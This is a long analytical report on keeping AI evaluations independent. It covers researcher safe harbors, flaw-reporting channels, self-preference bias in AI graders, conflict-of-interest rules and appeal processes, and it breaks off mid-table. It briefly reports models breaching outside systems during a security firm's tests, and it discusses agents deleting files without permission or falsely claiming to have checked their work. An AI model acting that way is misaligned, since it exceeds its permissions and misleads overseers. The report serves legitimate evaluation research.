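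HackerOne has written a standard promise for companies. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue or report people for good-faith AI research, even when they bypass technical protections. If someone else sues a researcher, the company will help make it known that the research was in good faith. The wording defines good faith by the purpose of the research and the care taken to avoid harm, so a researcher can cite specific criteria in a dispute.

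The promise not to close accounts is harder for companies to accept, because a biology researcher and a would-be attacker can type the same prompts. A company that had to keep both accounts open until it could tell them apart might let the attacker finish. Temporary suspension with a quick outside review would be safer than a complete ban on closing accounts, and would still protect researchers from losing access because of an unwelcome finding.

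Legislators have done little to fill the gap. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten US state bills on advanced AI and found that none had a safe harbor for security research that uses AI. Disclose.io argues that the bills could discourage research even though they regulate developers rather than researchers, but it campaigns for safe harbors and is not a neutral source.

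### Shared reporting channels

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, but the person who finds it usually has to tell each company separately. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks researchers to do this. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. Anthropic's HackerOne form did, but neither of OpenAI's two forms did, so a tester afraid of losing access can report more safely to Anthropic.

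FLARE-AI introduces a reporting system of the same name. The system has only six required questions and accepts reports of any kind of flaw, as Longpre and other researchers had recommended in 2025. Users can download their report or send it to several developers, security agencies and public databases at once. A company would find it harder to bury a report that other organizations also had.

The system has wide support, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Its designers consulted 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several of the organizations that worked on it have committed to connecting their own systems to it. A company that receives a report this way doesn't have to accept it, pay for it or let the researcher publish. The system also wouldn't help OpenAI's biology testers, whose nondisclosure agreement presumably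 bars them from sending their findings to anyone else.

Companies that learn of a problem at the same time may still disclose it at different times. In late July 2026, the security firm Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached outside systems during its tests. Irregular considered the breaches a single issue, but the four companies disclosed them separately, with Google last, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). A shared channel would prevent this only if the companies also agreed on a publication date and had an outside coordinator decide any requests for delay.

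## Are AI graders biased toward models from their own maker?

Contests and leaderboards can produce far more material than people can grade. In one week of 2026, Arena recorded about 160,000 tasks in its Agent Mode, where visitors give AI agents whole jobs. The agents ran about 936,000 commands in bash, a text interface for controlling a computer. According to *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025), Gray Swan's contests had produced 60,000 rule violations by the end of 2025. A person spending two minutes on each violation would need 2,000 hours to check them all, without looking at any failed attacks.

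AI models can grade answers quickly and cheaply, but many of the models that organizers use as graders come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are also entrants. An organizer who replaces volunteers with GPT or Claude lets one entrant's product help decide the ranking. This could skew the ranking even if the company does nothing improper, because the grader may favor answers that resemble its own.

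### Separating bias from quality

Self-preference is the part of a grader's score for its maker's model that independent experts, or a check against verified answers, wouldn't support. Ranking that model first isn't enough to show bias, since it may be the best. AI graders may also score all models more generously than people do. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier studies for confusing bias with real differences in quality, or for assuming that people and AI graders use a rating scale in the same way.

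Suppose company A's model grades answers from three companies out of 10, and experts grade the same answers.

| Answers from | AI grader (made by A) | Experts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 8.2 | 7.2 | +1.0 |
| Company B | 7.9 | 7.4 | +0.5 |
| Company C | 6.9 | 6.4 | +0.5 |

The grader gives B and C half a point more than the experts do, which is ordinary leniency. It gives A a full point more, so its self-preference is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. That is enough to put A ahead of B, although the experts preferred B. Someone with only the grader's scores would see A 0.8 points above the average of its rivals and couldn't tell that only 0.3 points of that lead were deserved.

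The calculation is only as reliable as the experts' judgments. Anyone can verify the answer to a mathematics problem, but Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that most earlier studies used subjective tasks, where it is hard to say whether a model was wrong to prefer its own answer.

### Evidence of a large bias

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) examines self-preference in medicine. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answered 620 questions that practicing physicians had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers, which were unnamed and in random order. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight favored their own answers,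 including models whose answers were among the weakest.

This comparison uses other AI models as the reference, not physicians, so perhaps each model saw merits in its own answer that the others missed. But the eight models can't all be right. Places one to eight average 4.5, whatever the correct order. A gap of 1.22 means that the models put their own answers in about place 3.4 on average, so they overrated them by roughly one place. (The rest of the gap arises because each rival, by moving its own answer up, pushes the others down.)

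The bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, when the models ranked conversations with simulated patients. It persisted when the researchers removed the grading criteria.

In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose them. For example, if people chose a model's answer in 40% of comparisons, a 70% increase would mean the model chose it in 68%. On Arena's scale, that would move the model from 70 points behind its opponent to 131 points ahead.

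Self-preference may be even stronger when the alternative is a person's writing. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes a study of simulated hiring in which employers used an AI model to screen résumés. Applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. This comparison isn't between models from different labs, so the figures don't carry over to a leaderboard.

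### Evidence of a small one

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no self-preference, using answers to the same questions from three models and a calculation much like the one in the table above. It compared each judge's scores with human scores, then subtracted the average difference for judges from other families. The remaining differences were between −0.035 and +0.028 standard deviations, well within the range expected from chance. By comparison, a shift of 1.22 places among eight is about half a standard deviation. Ranks and scores aren't strictly comparable, but the two results are too far apart for that to be the main reason. The judges and tasks were different, and self-preference probably varies with both.

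In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), models judged stories written by other models and favored their own family only slightly.

Comparing a judge's scores for its own work with its scores for other models' work can also be misleading. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges. Before any correction, Kimi K2.6 scored its own work 1.09 points higher than other models' and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 looked the most impartial, with gaps of less than a tenth of a point, but they gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores, and a judge that can barely tell good work from bad will also show little bias.

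A weak grader can seem to favor its own answers when it doesn't. When a model gets a question wrong, it may vote for its own wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, and it might have voted for the same mistake from another model. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore compared a judge's votes when its own answer was involved with its votes when another model's was. If a judge picks its own wrong answers 60% of the time and other models' wrong answers 55% of the time, only the five-point difference is self-preference. The researchers estimated that correcting for this could reduce measurement error by 89.6%.

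This criticism doesn't refute the medical result, because Ansari and colleagues compared different judges' rankings of the same answer. But a judge that misunderstands a medical question could still prefer its own answer because it repeats the same mistake when grading. This would harm a patient or a rival lab as much as favoritism would.

### Preference leakage

A grader can also favor another company's models. Developers often train a small model on answers from a larger one, and the small model picks up some of the larger one's habits. If the larger model then grades the small one, it may reward those habits, a bias called preference leakage.

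*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that every AI judge tested favored "student" models trained on that judge's outputs. The bias was stronger for smaller students and for certain types of question, and it was especially hard to detect on subjective questions.

The first evaluation of Vicuna raised a similar concern because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers and the judge was GPT-4, also an OpenAI model. Nobody seems to have measured whether this connection raised Vicuna's scores.

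Leakage makes conflicts of interest harder to list. An organizer can easily see that a GPT grader and a GPT entrant have the same maker. But the organizer may be unable to find out whether another company's model was trained on GPT's answers, because developers don't always publish their training data.

### Arena's graders

In 2025, Arena dismissed one of Singh and colleagues' results partly because the test used an AI judge and no human labels. Arena has since started using AI graders itself. It still ranks chat models mainly by human votes, and some of its agent scores depend on buttons that users press to approve or reject the work. The measures below use, or probably use, an AI grader.

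| Measure | What needs grading | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| AutoEval | Answers from new models, until enough people have voted | A model Arena trained to predict human votes |
| Factuality ranking, July 2026 | More than 2 million claims in models' answers | AI search agents, which Arena's announcement doesn't name |
| Alignment Index, October 2026 | More than 90,000 agent sessions | Not named in Arena's announcement |
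| Bash Reliability, October 2026 | Whether a command failed because of the agent's mistake | An "LLM judge" (a large language model), which the announcement doesn't name |
| Agent safety ranking, December 2026 | 55,125 responses to dangerous requests | A separate set of models, not named in news coverage |

Bash Reliability shows why an organizer might accept the risk of bias. Arena previously used simple rules to detect failed commands, but they sometimes flagged correct tests and empty searches as failures, or missed hidden errors. The AI judge that replaced them considers what the command was for and what caused any error. Many models' scores shifted after the switch, but Arena changed the scoring formula at the same time, so the shifts don't show whether the judge favors certain models.

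A biased judge here would change the ranking only of models with close scores. Bash Reliability is one of four signals in Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covered 69 models and about 1.06 million sessions on November 22. If the index is a simple average of the four, as in Arena's original method for agents, a bias of 8 points in one signal moves a model by 2 points overall. That was the gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5 in third place and Gemini 4 Neon in fourth. Claude Fable 5.2 led by 107 points, and a bias in one signal would have to be an implausible 428 points to produce that lead.

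The Alignment Index leaves more room for interpretation. A grader has to decide whether an agent exceeded its instructions or falsely claimed to have checked its work, and with 90,000 sessions, most of that grading was probably done by an AI. Suppose two models, one of them from the grader's own maker, each delete files without permission in 2% of sessions. If the grader catches 90% of the other company's failures but only 70% of its own maker's, the reported rates would be 1.8% and 1.4%, and readers would wrongly conclude that the maker's model was safer. Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers. They come from three different companies, so the results don't point to favoritism for any one of them.

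The factuality ranking has a clearer pattern. Arena found that OpenAI's and Grok's scores rise or stay flat when factual accuracy gets more weight, while Anthropic's and Google's fall or stay flat. OpenAI's models may make fewer false claims. If the search agents run on an OpenAI model, self-preference could instead explain OpenAI's results, but it would not easily explain Grok's. Arena offers this ranking as an option and gives factuality a default weight of 25%, so human votes still count for most of the score.

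The agent safety ranking covers 15 open-weight models so far. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and ran each one five times on every model. Compliance ranged from 3.6% of runs for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. Self-preference of the size found so far probably wouldn't create a gap that wide. Arena plans to apply the method to GPT, Claude and Gemini, and who grades will matter more then because one of those models could be grading its own family.

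### Graders in red-teaming contests

It is unclear which company's models Gray Swan used as graders in its 2025 contests. In the late 2025 contest, code first checked whether an agent had taken the harmful action, so the AI grader could only reject attacks that had passed this check. Claude Opus 4.5 did much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the code check alone, and a biased grader can't explain that result.

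Self-preference could even count against the grader's own maker in a red-teaming contest. A grader that overrates answers from its maker's models might judge a vague weapon recipe to be detailed and complete, and so record a successful attack on the model that wrote it. It might instead judge a harmful answer from one of those models to be harmless. Studies of which answer a grader rates higher can't show which of these errors happens. Anthropic's classifier test couldn't favor one lab over another, because only Anthropic's models were under attack, but a lenient grader could still have made the company's filters look stronger.

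Some contests don't need an AI grader. Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, which ranks AI agents on security tasks, uses programs to check every result, for instance against the known location of a vulnerability. This works only when the organizer can define a correct result in advance.

### Do the remedies work?

Hiding the models' names, which helps with human voters, does little to reduce bias in AI graders. Ansari and colleagues had hidden the names when they found the 1.22-place bias, and revealing them reduced it by 0.094 places. Mahbub and Feng note in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* that models can often tell their own writing from other models' without a label. An earlier paper, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, reported an experiment in which models favored their own text more as they became better at recognizing it.

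An organizer could rewrite the answers to disguise which model wrote them, but rewriting can itself change the verdict. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) reports on a study by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University in which GPT-4o often switched its choice after the researchers rewrote an answer as a comprehensive list.

Using a panel of graders from several makers reduces the effect of self-preference on scores. If five companies each supply a grader that adds 0.5 points to its own maker's score, each company gains 0.1 points in the panel's average. A sixth company with no grader on the panel gains nothing, so small labs remain at a slight disadvantage. The organizer can remove this disadvantage by not letting graders judge models from their own maker, as long as it also corrects for some graders being harsher than others.

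A panel can't remove errors that its members share. If each grader's errors have variance σ² and the errors of any two graders have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n graders is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With five independent graders, 20% of the original variance remains. If the graders' errors have a correlation of 0.6, 68% remains, and adding more graders can't reduce it below 60%. AI models are likely to make correlated errors because they are trained on much of the same public text, and sometimes on each other's answers. If all five graders favor long lists as much as GPT-4o does, they will all rate the longer list higher, and the organizer may mistake their agreement for accuracy. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* also warns that consensus among AI judges is not the same as agreement with people.

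Calibration on human labels addresses shared errors because the labels come from outside the panel. Arena adjusts its fact-checkers' probabilities using claims whose truth has been verified. But a grader can be well calibrated overall and still be biased. Suppose it gives each claim from two labs a 90% chance of being true, when 85% of the first lab's claims and 95% of the second's are true. With equal numbers of claims, the grader is right on average, but it overrates the first lab by five points and underrates the second by five. Arena would need to check calibration separately for each lab to find this bias.

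*DSArena* (2026), which describes a crowd leaderboard for data analysis, includes a more direct check. Three AI judges, including one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, voted on 500 comparisons that people had already voted on, and a separate ranking was computed from each judge's votes. Organizers can use this design to see whether a lab's models do better when its own model judges than when people vote. However, 500 comparisons may be too few. If 100 of them involve the judge's own model family, the margin of error on that family's win rate is about 10 percentage points either way.

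Spot checks take less work than grading everything by hand and can target self-preference. An organizer could randomly draw 400 verdicts on models from the grader's own family and 400 on other models, then have experts grade them without seeing the model names or the original verdicts. If the experts disagree with the grader about 10% of the time, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about four percentage points. The check would probably miss a two-point bias but should detect an eight-point one. At five minutes per verdict, it would take about 67 hours of expert time, even in a contest with a million attacks.

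## Which rules on money, roles and disclosure protect independence?

An organizer who discovers that an AI grader favors one lab's models has to decide whether to say so publicly, which is harder if that lab is a major customer. Rules on money, roles and disclosure can give such decisions to people with less at stake. Several organizations have proposed such rules since 2025, but mostly for professional testers rather than volunteers or voting sites.

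### The new standards and whom they bind

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organizations that test AI systems, published a standard called AEF-1 on December 4, 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AEF-1 includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in and sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. For example, the company that makes the system must not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest.

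In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum asked labs to admit embedded evaluators, outside testers who get access similar to that of senior employees. The Forum says in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) that labs should not own or govern these evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find. Arena sells reports to labs, so it wouldn't qualify as an embedded evaluator.

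*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of a lab's whole organization, not just its models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), run by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, led the work. It would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the lab and require a waiting period for people who move between labs and auditing firms. It also calls for an oversight body that could revoke an auditor's credentials. The Decoder reported that AVERI itself received part of its $7.5 million in funding from AI company employees. METR, another evaluator, refuses donations from employees of leading labs.

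The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to law. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Appendix 3.5 requires developers who sign to have independent external evaluators test their models. A developer is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. A stricter definition of independence makes the second exemption easier to claim, because fewer evaluators qualify.

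None of these documents binds a crowd leaderboard or a volunteer contest. AEF-1 and AVERI's proposals are voluntary, and the EU code puts its duties on developers. A *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from a network of nine countries and the EU, is also only guidance. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines projects including international joint tests, notes that AEF-1 fits some of them imperfectly. Organizers who want to be independent therefore have to choose their own rules.

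### Pooled payment and random assignment

If several labs pay into a common fund and a lottery assigns the evaluators, no lab can reward a friendly evaluator with more work. A ban on bonuses for good results doesn't prevent such rewards, as Brundage and colleagues point out, because an evaluator may still expect a favorable report to bring in the next contract.

A contest organizer could collect equal, nonrefundable payments from five labs before the first attack, keep the money at a university, and draw outside judges by lot. A lab that disliked the results could refuse to pay for the next contest, but the organizer would lose a fifth of the budget instead of all of it. A leaderboard can't use a lottery in the same way, because there is only one Arena, but it could choose its auditing firm by lot.

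The best evidence for paying auditors centrally and assigning them at random comes from the Gujarat trial, where false reporting fell sharply, though the trial also made other changes. Brundage and colleagues found so little evidence on alternative payment models that they didn't recommend one. They list insurers, regulators, business users and industry levies as possible sources of money. Insurers are promising because they lose money if an auditor understates a risk.

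Two proposals would put this into practice for AI audits. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) recommends a federal body that would accredit auditors, assign them to labs and finance the system with industry fees. The fees would be opt-in, so a lab could stay out of the system. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading labs, start a common fund. This would stop any one lab from cutting off money to an evaluator whose work it disliked, but the labs could still do so together.

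Labs can also get around a pool by hiring the evaluator for other work or by giving it things other than money. METR takes no funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. This is much less worrying than a large contract, but METR would have to pay for access if a lab stopped providing it for free.

A simpler option is to cap the share of revenue that comes from any one client. Brundage and colleagues report that other industries commonly set the threshold at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm with no other income would need at least ten clients to meet a 10% cap and seven to meet a 15% one. They acknowledge that there may not be enough leading labs for that. An evaluator would then need customers outside the group it evaluates.

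### Separating sales from ranking

Arena could keep its income from labs while barring its sales staff from decisions about the public ranking. The ranking team would have no access to sales figures and no bonuses tied to them. The team would also record its reason whenever it departed from a standard rule, for example by showing one model more often. Arena's published policy on listing and testing models does not require this separation between sales and ranking.

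Financial auditors have to keep auditing separate from consulting, and Brundage and colleagues want the same rule for AI. Nobody seems to have measured how much this separation would reduce bias on a leaderboard. It would probably help most with small discretionary decisions, where a salesperson might otherwise ask for a favor. It would help less with decisions by the chief executive, who is responsible for both teams, or by employees whose shares gain value when sales rise.

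Arena could go further and transfer the ranking to a nonprofit with its own board. The company would fund the ranking under a multi-year contract, so it couldn't cut the budget after an unwelcome result. This would cost more because it would duplicate some staff and systems, and the nonprofit would still worry about renewal as the contract neared its end.

Outsiders could use the record of exceptions to check whether the separation worked. Suppose customers' models made up half of those on the site but received 30 of 40 favorable exceptions. Chance alone would give them 30 or more only about one time in a thousand. The cause could be innocent, such as customers releasing more new models, but Arena would have to explain it.

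### Recusal and exclusion

Recusal means a judge with a tie to an entrant takes no part in judging that entrant. Exclusion keeps the person off the panel. Both address personal and career ties, and depend on which ties count and for how long.

AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether staff "simultaneously work for" the company under evaluation or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that this misses people who have just left a lab, recently advised one or are discussing a job there. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one member of its team was discussing a job with the company, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the checklist question. METR disclosed more than the question required, and Bak-Coleman links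 to those disclosures. None of his examples shows that a tie to a company changed a finding.

An evaluator's ties to competitors of the lab it assesses are harder to handle. Anthropic invested in the AI company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't bar the arrangement on that ground. Disclosure alone seems too weak if the investor has any control over the evaluator, because a competitor may gain when the assessed lab gets a bad report. It isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

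A rule against all ties to competitors would leave some contests without enough judges. If 12 people are qualified to judge biology attacks on models from five labs, and each lab has ties to a different two of them, the rule would disqualify ten.

| Rule | Judges available for each lab's model |
|---|---|
| Exclude anyone with a tie to any lab in the contest | 2 |
| Recuse judges only from labs they have ties to | 10 |
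| Recuse judges from those labs and their competitors | 2 |

All five labs compete with each other, so the third rule excludes as many people as the first. According to Bak-Coleman, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology use a compromise for their medical guidelines. Panelists with ties to a company, including one that makes a competing product, can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations affected. A contest could similarly let a lab's biologist explain why a recipe would fail, then leave the verdict to others.

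Experts are in short supply. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organizations specializing in safety evaluation have only a few hundred full-time employees focused on the most advanced AI. They suggest letting people who recently worked at labs do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor without such ties. They also note that the lead could become a figurehead while the former lab employee does the real work, and that requiring the lead to sign the findings may help.

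Judging from the Swedish fellowship data, recusal doesn't stop other judges from favoring a colleague's friends, so organizers should also hide entrants' names. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating evaluators to reduce bias from familiarity, but in a small field the replacement may have the same ties. If nearly everyone qualified is also competing, the organizer may have to let entrants grade each other, which requires different safeguards.

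A crowd leaderboard can't investigate thousands of voters, but it could ask lab employees to identify themselves when they log in, then discard their votes on their employer's models. Dishonest employees wouldn't comply, but the rule would be easy to adopt and would make it clear that such votes are cheating.

### A register that labs can't edit

A public register of submissions addresses selective disclosure. Before a test begins, the organizer records which lab submitted the model and when, and the entry stays public even if the lab abandons the model. Clinical trials are the best precedent, because the advantage of sponsors' drugs shrank after medical journals began to require registration.

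*The Leaderboard Illusion* suggested limiting labs to three variants at a time, but that limit alone would be easy to get around. If each test took two weeks, a lab could test 27 variants in 18 weeks without having more than three on the site at once. A limit on the total number tested before each release would work better. If the variants are equally good and each gets 3,000 votes, choosing the highest-scoring of three adds about 5 points to the score on average, compared with about 13 for the highest-scoring of 27.

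*The Leaderboard Illusion* concedes that private testing helps developers, and exposing every failed prototype immediately might lead them to stop testing on the site. When a lab releases a model, the organizer could publish the number of variants the lab tested, then publish their scores six months later, when most of the prototypes would be obsolete.

Labs might respond by testing variants with paid raters elsewhere and submitting only the winner to Arena. This wouldn't inflate the winner's Arena score through luck, because a variant that was lucky with the paid raters has no reason to be lucky again with Arena's voters. Submitting variants through a subsidiary or a friendly company would be a more serious evasion, so the register should record who developed a model as well as who submitted it.

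Red-teaming contests also need a register, which should list models rather than variants. A lab that enters a contest should agree in advance to let the organizer publish its name and results. Under that rule, Gray Swan couldn't have withheld the names of seven models at the labs' request in 2025. Some labs might have stayed out, but readers would have known which ones took part.

### Appeals to an outside body

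Appeals to an outside body limit the organizer's control over individual verdicts. They matter most in contests and bug bounties, where one decision can determine who gets paid. The UK AI Security Institute's role in appeals during Gray Swan's spring 2025 challenge shows that a large contest can arrange them, but there seem to be no published figures on how often the institute overturned a verdict.

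Reviewing appeals is manageable for a contest with 600 submissions. If participants appealed one verdict in ten and two reviewers each spent 20 minutes on every appeal, the reviews would take 40 hours in total. To discourage people from appealing everything, the organizer could give each participant two appeals and return one whenever it succeeded.

The reviewers should also check a random sample of accepted attacks, because participants won't appeal verdicts in their favor. A contest could let labs challenge accepted attacks on their models, but labs have more staff and money than most participants and could overwhelm a small panel. Brundage and colleagues propose letting companies correct factual errors at fixed points in an audit, recording their objections and sending unresolved disputes to arbitration. A contest could apply the same limits to labs.

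An organizer can weaken appeals by choosing a friendly panel or by making the most important decisions final. In a bug bounty, the company might let outsiders review whether a flaw exists but not how severe it is, even though severity determines the reward. The organizer should name the panel and publish its powers before the contest or bounty opens. The panel also needs the original records, because if it sees only the organizer's summary, it may repeat any mistakes in that summary.

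### Data for outside audits

Canada's government recommends that evaluators "maximize transparency" by default and publish enough for others to repeat their work where feasible (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*). Such openness makes any favoritism harder to hide. Arena releases only a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check its calculations but can't look for missing votes or tests.

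An auditor with access to the complete records could check for omissions with a fairly small sample. If Arena had wrongly left 1% of battles out of its calculations, tracing 300 randomly chosen battles would give the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. Private tests are rarer and more important, so the auditor should check all of them.

Publishing all the data would expose personal information in conversations and help both vote riggers and people looking for dangerous instructions. A sensible compromise is to publish part of the data after a delay and let an auditor see the rest under a confidentiality agreement. Some tests already depend on this kind of secrecy, including a US National Institute of Standards and Technology program that tests voluntarily submitted models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

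A company can use the confidentiality agreement to suppress results. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to request redactions only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as privacy, security and intellectual property. A leaderboard could adopt the same rule and let its auditor publish the conclusions without permission. Otherwise, the company could commission an audit and withhold a bad result.

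### Does disclosing an interest help?

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt, but it can make biased advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar more closely gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, others when they were high. The researchers disclosed the second arrangement to some of the estimators.

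Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the estimators didn't know about this incentive and about $24 when they did. The estimators discounted the advice more after the disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate to compensate for the discount they expect, and may also feel freer to mislead people who have been warned.

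Later experiments showed this isn't inevitable. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found in 2009 that disclosure worked better when people could punish biased advisers. In *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (2013), Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found little effect in either direction. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein reported in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it.

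These experiments were short laboratory games, whereas a leaderboard operator has a reputation to protect. But leaderboard readers face the same difficulty as the estimators. Knowing that OpenAI is a customer of Arena doesn't tell them whether to subtract 20 points from OpenAI's score or none. The experiments are a good reason not to let disclosure replace recusal or an audit, but they don't justify secrecy, which kept FrontierMath's contributors from making an informed choice.

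Disclosure is most useful when it triggers another rule. A contest judge who discloses a job offer from a lab should stop judging that lab's models. If a leaderboard discloses that one customer provides more than 15% of its revenue, its auditor should examine the decisions affecting that customer. Disclosures also need dates and rough amounts, because "we work with leading AI companies" could describe either a $500 sponsorship or most of a firm's income.

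### What if the labs refuse?

Labs may withdraw from evaluations they can't influence. The Frontier Model Forum supports outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves a lot to its members' judgment. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators may soften their conclusions because they need access to future models. Pooled funding wouldn't solve this, since a lab can pay its share and still refuse access.

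An organizer's bargaining power depends on what it wants to test. A lab can't easily keep a public model off a leaderboard or stop anyone from attacking an open-weight model, but it can withhold unreleased models, free use and technical help. If chats cost 2 cents each, an organizer could buy 100,000 of them for $2,000. The same number of longer agent tasks at 50 cents each would cost $50,000, which most volunteer groups couldn't afford without sponsors. Labs could also close the accounts used for testing, so the organizer would need their permission or a safe harbor.

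A lab that leaves Arena also loses the rankings that labs cite when they launch models, and customers might wonder why it withdrew while its rivals stayed. This pressure is much weaker if every lab leaves at once, or if a competing organizer offers easier terms. An organizer should make concessions on timing, confidentiality of dangerous material and factual corrections before it gives up the right to publish. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessments could do more to protect AI companies than people. An evaluation that labs can veto is a good example, because they can cite the favorable results and suppress the others.

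### Two workable packages

A volunteer contest and a commercial leaderboard should adopt different combinations of these safeguards.

| | Volunteer contest | Commercial leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Labs pay equal, nonrefundable shares before the start; none provides more than a quarter of the budget | The company names its lab customers, gives each one's approximate share of revenue, and fixes the ranking team's budget three years ahead |
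| Roles | Judges skip labs they have worked for, advised or discussed jobs with in the past two years | Sales staff, and investors with stakes in labs, take no part in ranking decisions |
| Submissions | The organizer names every model and fixes the pass mark before the first attack | The company publishes the number of private variants at each release and ranks models only on votes cast afterward |
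| Disputes | Two outsiders hear appeals and check a sample of accepted attacks | An outside panel hears labs' complaints about removals and exposure |
| Data | The organizer publishes all verdicts and the harmless transcripts, and gives dangerous ones to a government institute | An auditor chosen by lot examines the complete records every year and publishes its conclusions |

The contest package focuses on the judges because a few people make many subjective decisions. Volunteers can't afford a yearly audit, and a rule separating sales staff is unnecessary if there are none. The limit on ties is two years, rather than the four used by *PNAS*, because a small contest would struggle to find enough judges under a four-year limit. Even two years may be too strict in a field such as biology. In that case, the organizer could let people with older ties judge and show how the results would change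 without their verdicts.

A leaderboard needs less investigation of individual voters, since each has little influence. Its main problems are payments that continue from year to year and decisions about what to publish, so the package gives more weight to separation, variant counts and audits. The package doesn't ban private testing or require labs to publish failed prototypes, because later votes remove the effect of luck and the variant count shows readers how much selection occurred.

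Arena could afford this package. An audit costing $500,000 a year would take about 0.5% of its revenue at the June 2026 rate. Arena might lose more than that in sales if labs are paying partly in the hope of better treatment. A contest with almost no money could start by naming every model and setting the pass mark in advance, since neither requires an extra judge or a sponsor.

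## Can a contest be designed so that graders with a stake cannot gain?

Suppose only six people can judge whether a new kind of attack on an AI agent is original, and all six have entered the contest, so the organizer has them grade each other's entries. Even if none of them may grade their own entry, each can still improve their chances by marking down the strongest rival.

Impartial selection is a rule for choosing winners among people who grade each other, under which nobody's grades affect their own chance of winning. This removes the temptation to grade dishonestly in order to win.

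### Six entrants in two groups

Suppose each of the six entrants names the two best entries other than their own.

| Entrant | Names | Nominations received |
|---|---|---|
| Amir | Carl, Dana | 2 |
| Bea | Carl, Dana | 2 |
| Carl | Amir, Dana | 4 |
| Dana | Amir, Carl | 3 |
| Eli | Bea, Carl | 1 |
| Fay | Bea, Eli | 0 |

If a single prize goes to the person with the most nominations, Carl beats Dana by four to three. If Dana had nominated Fay instead of Carl, Carl and Dana would have tied with three each, so Dana misses a tie for first place by grading honestly.

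Now suppose there are two prizes. The organizer randomly splits the entrants into two groups of three, counts only nominations between the groups, and gives a prize to the entrant in each group with the most counted nominations. Here are two possible draws.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
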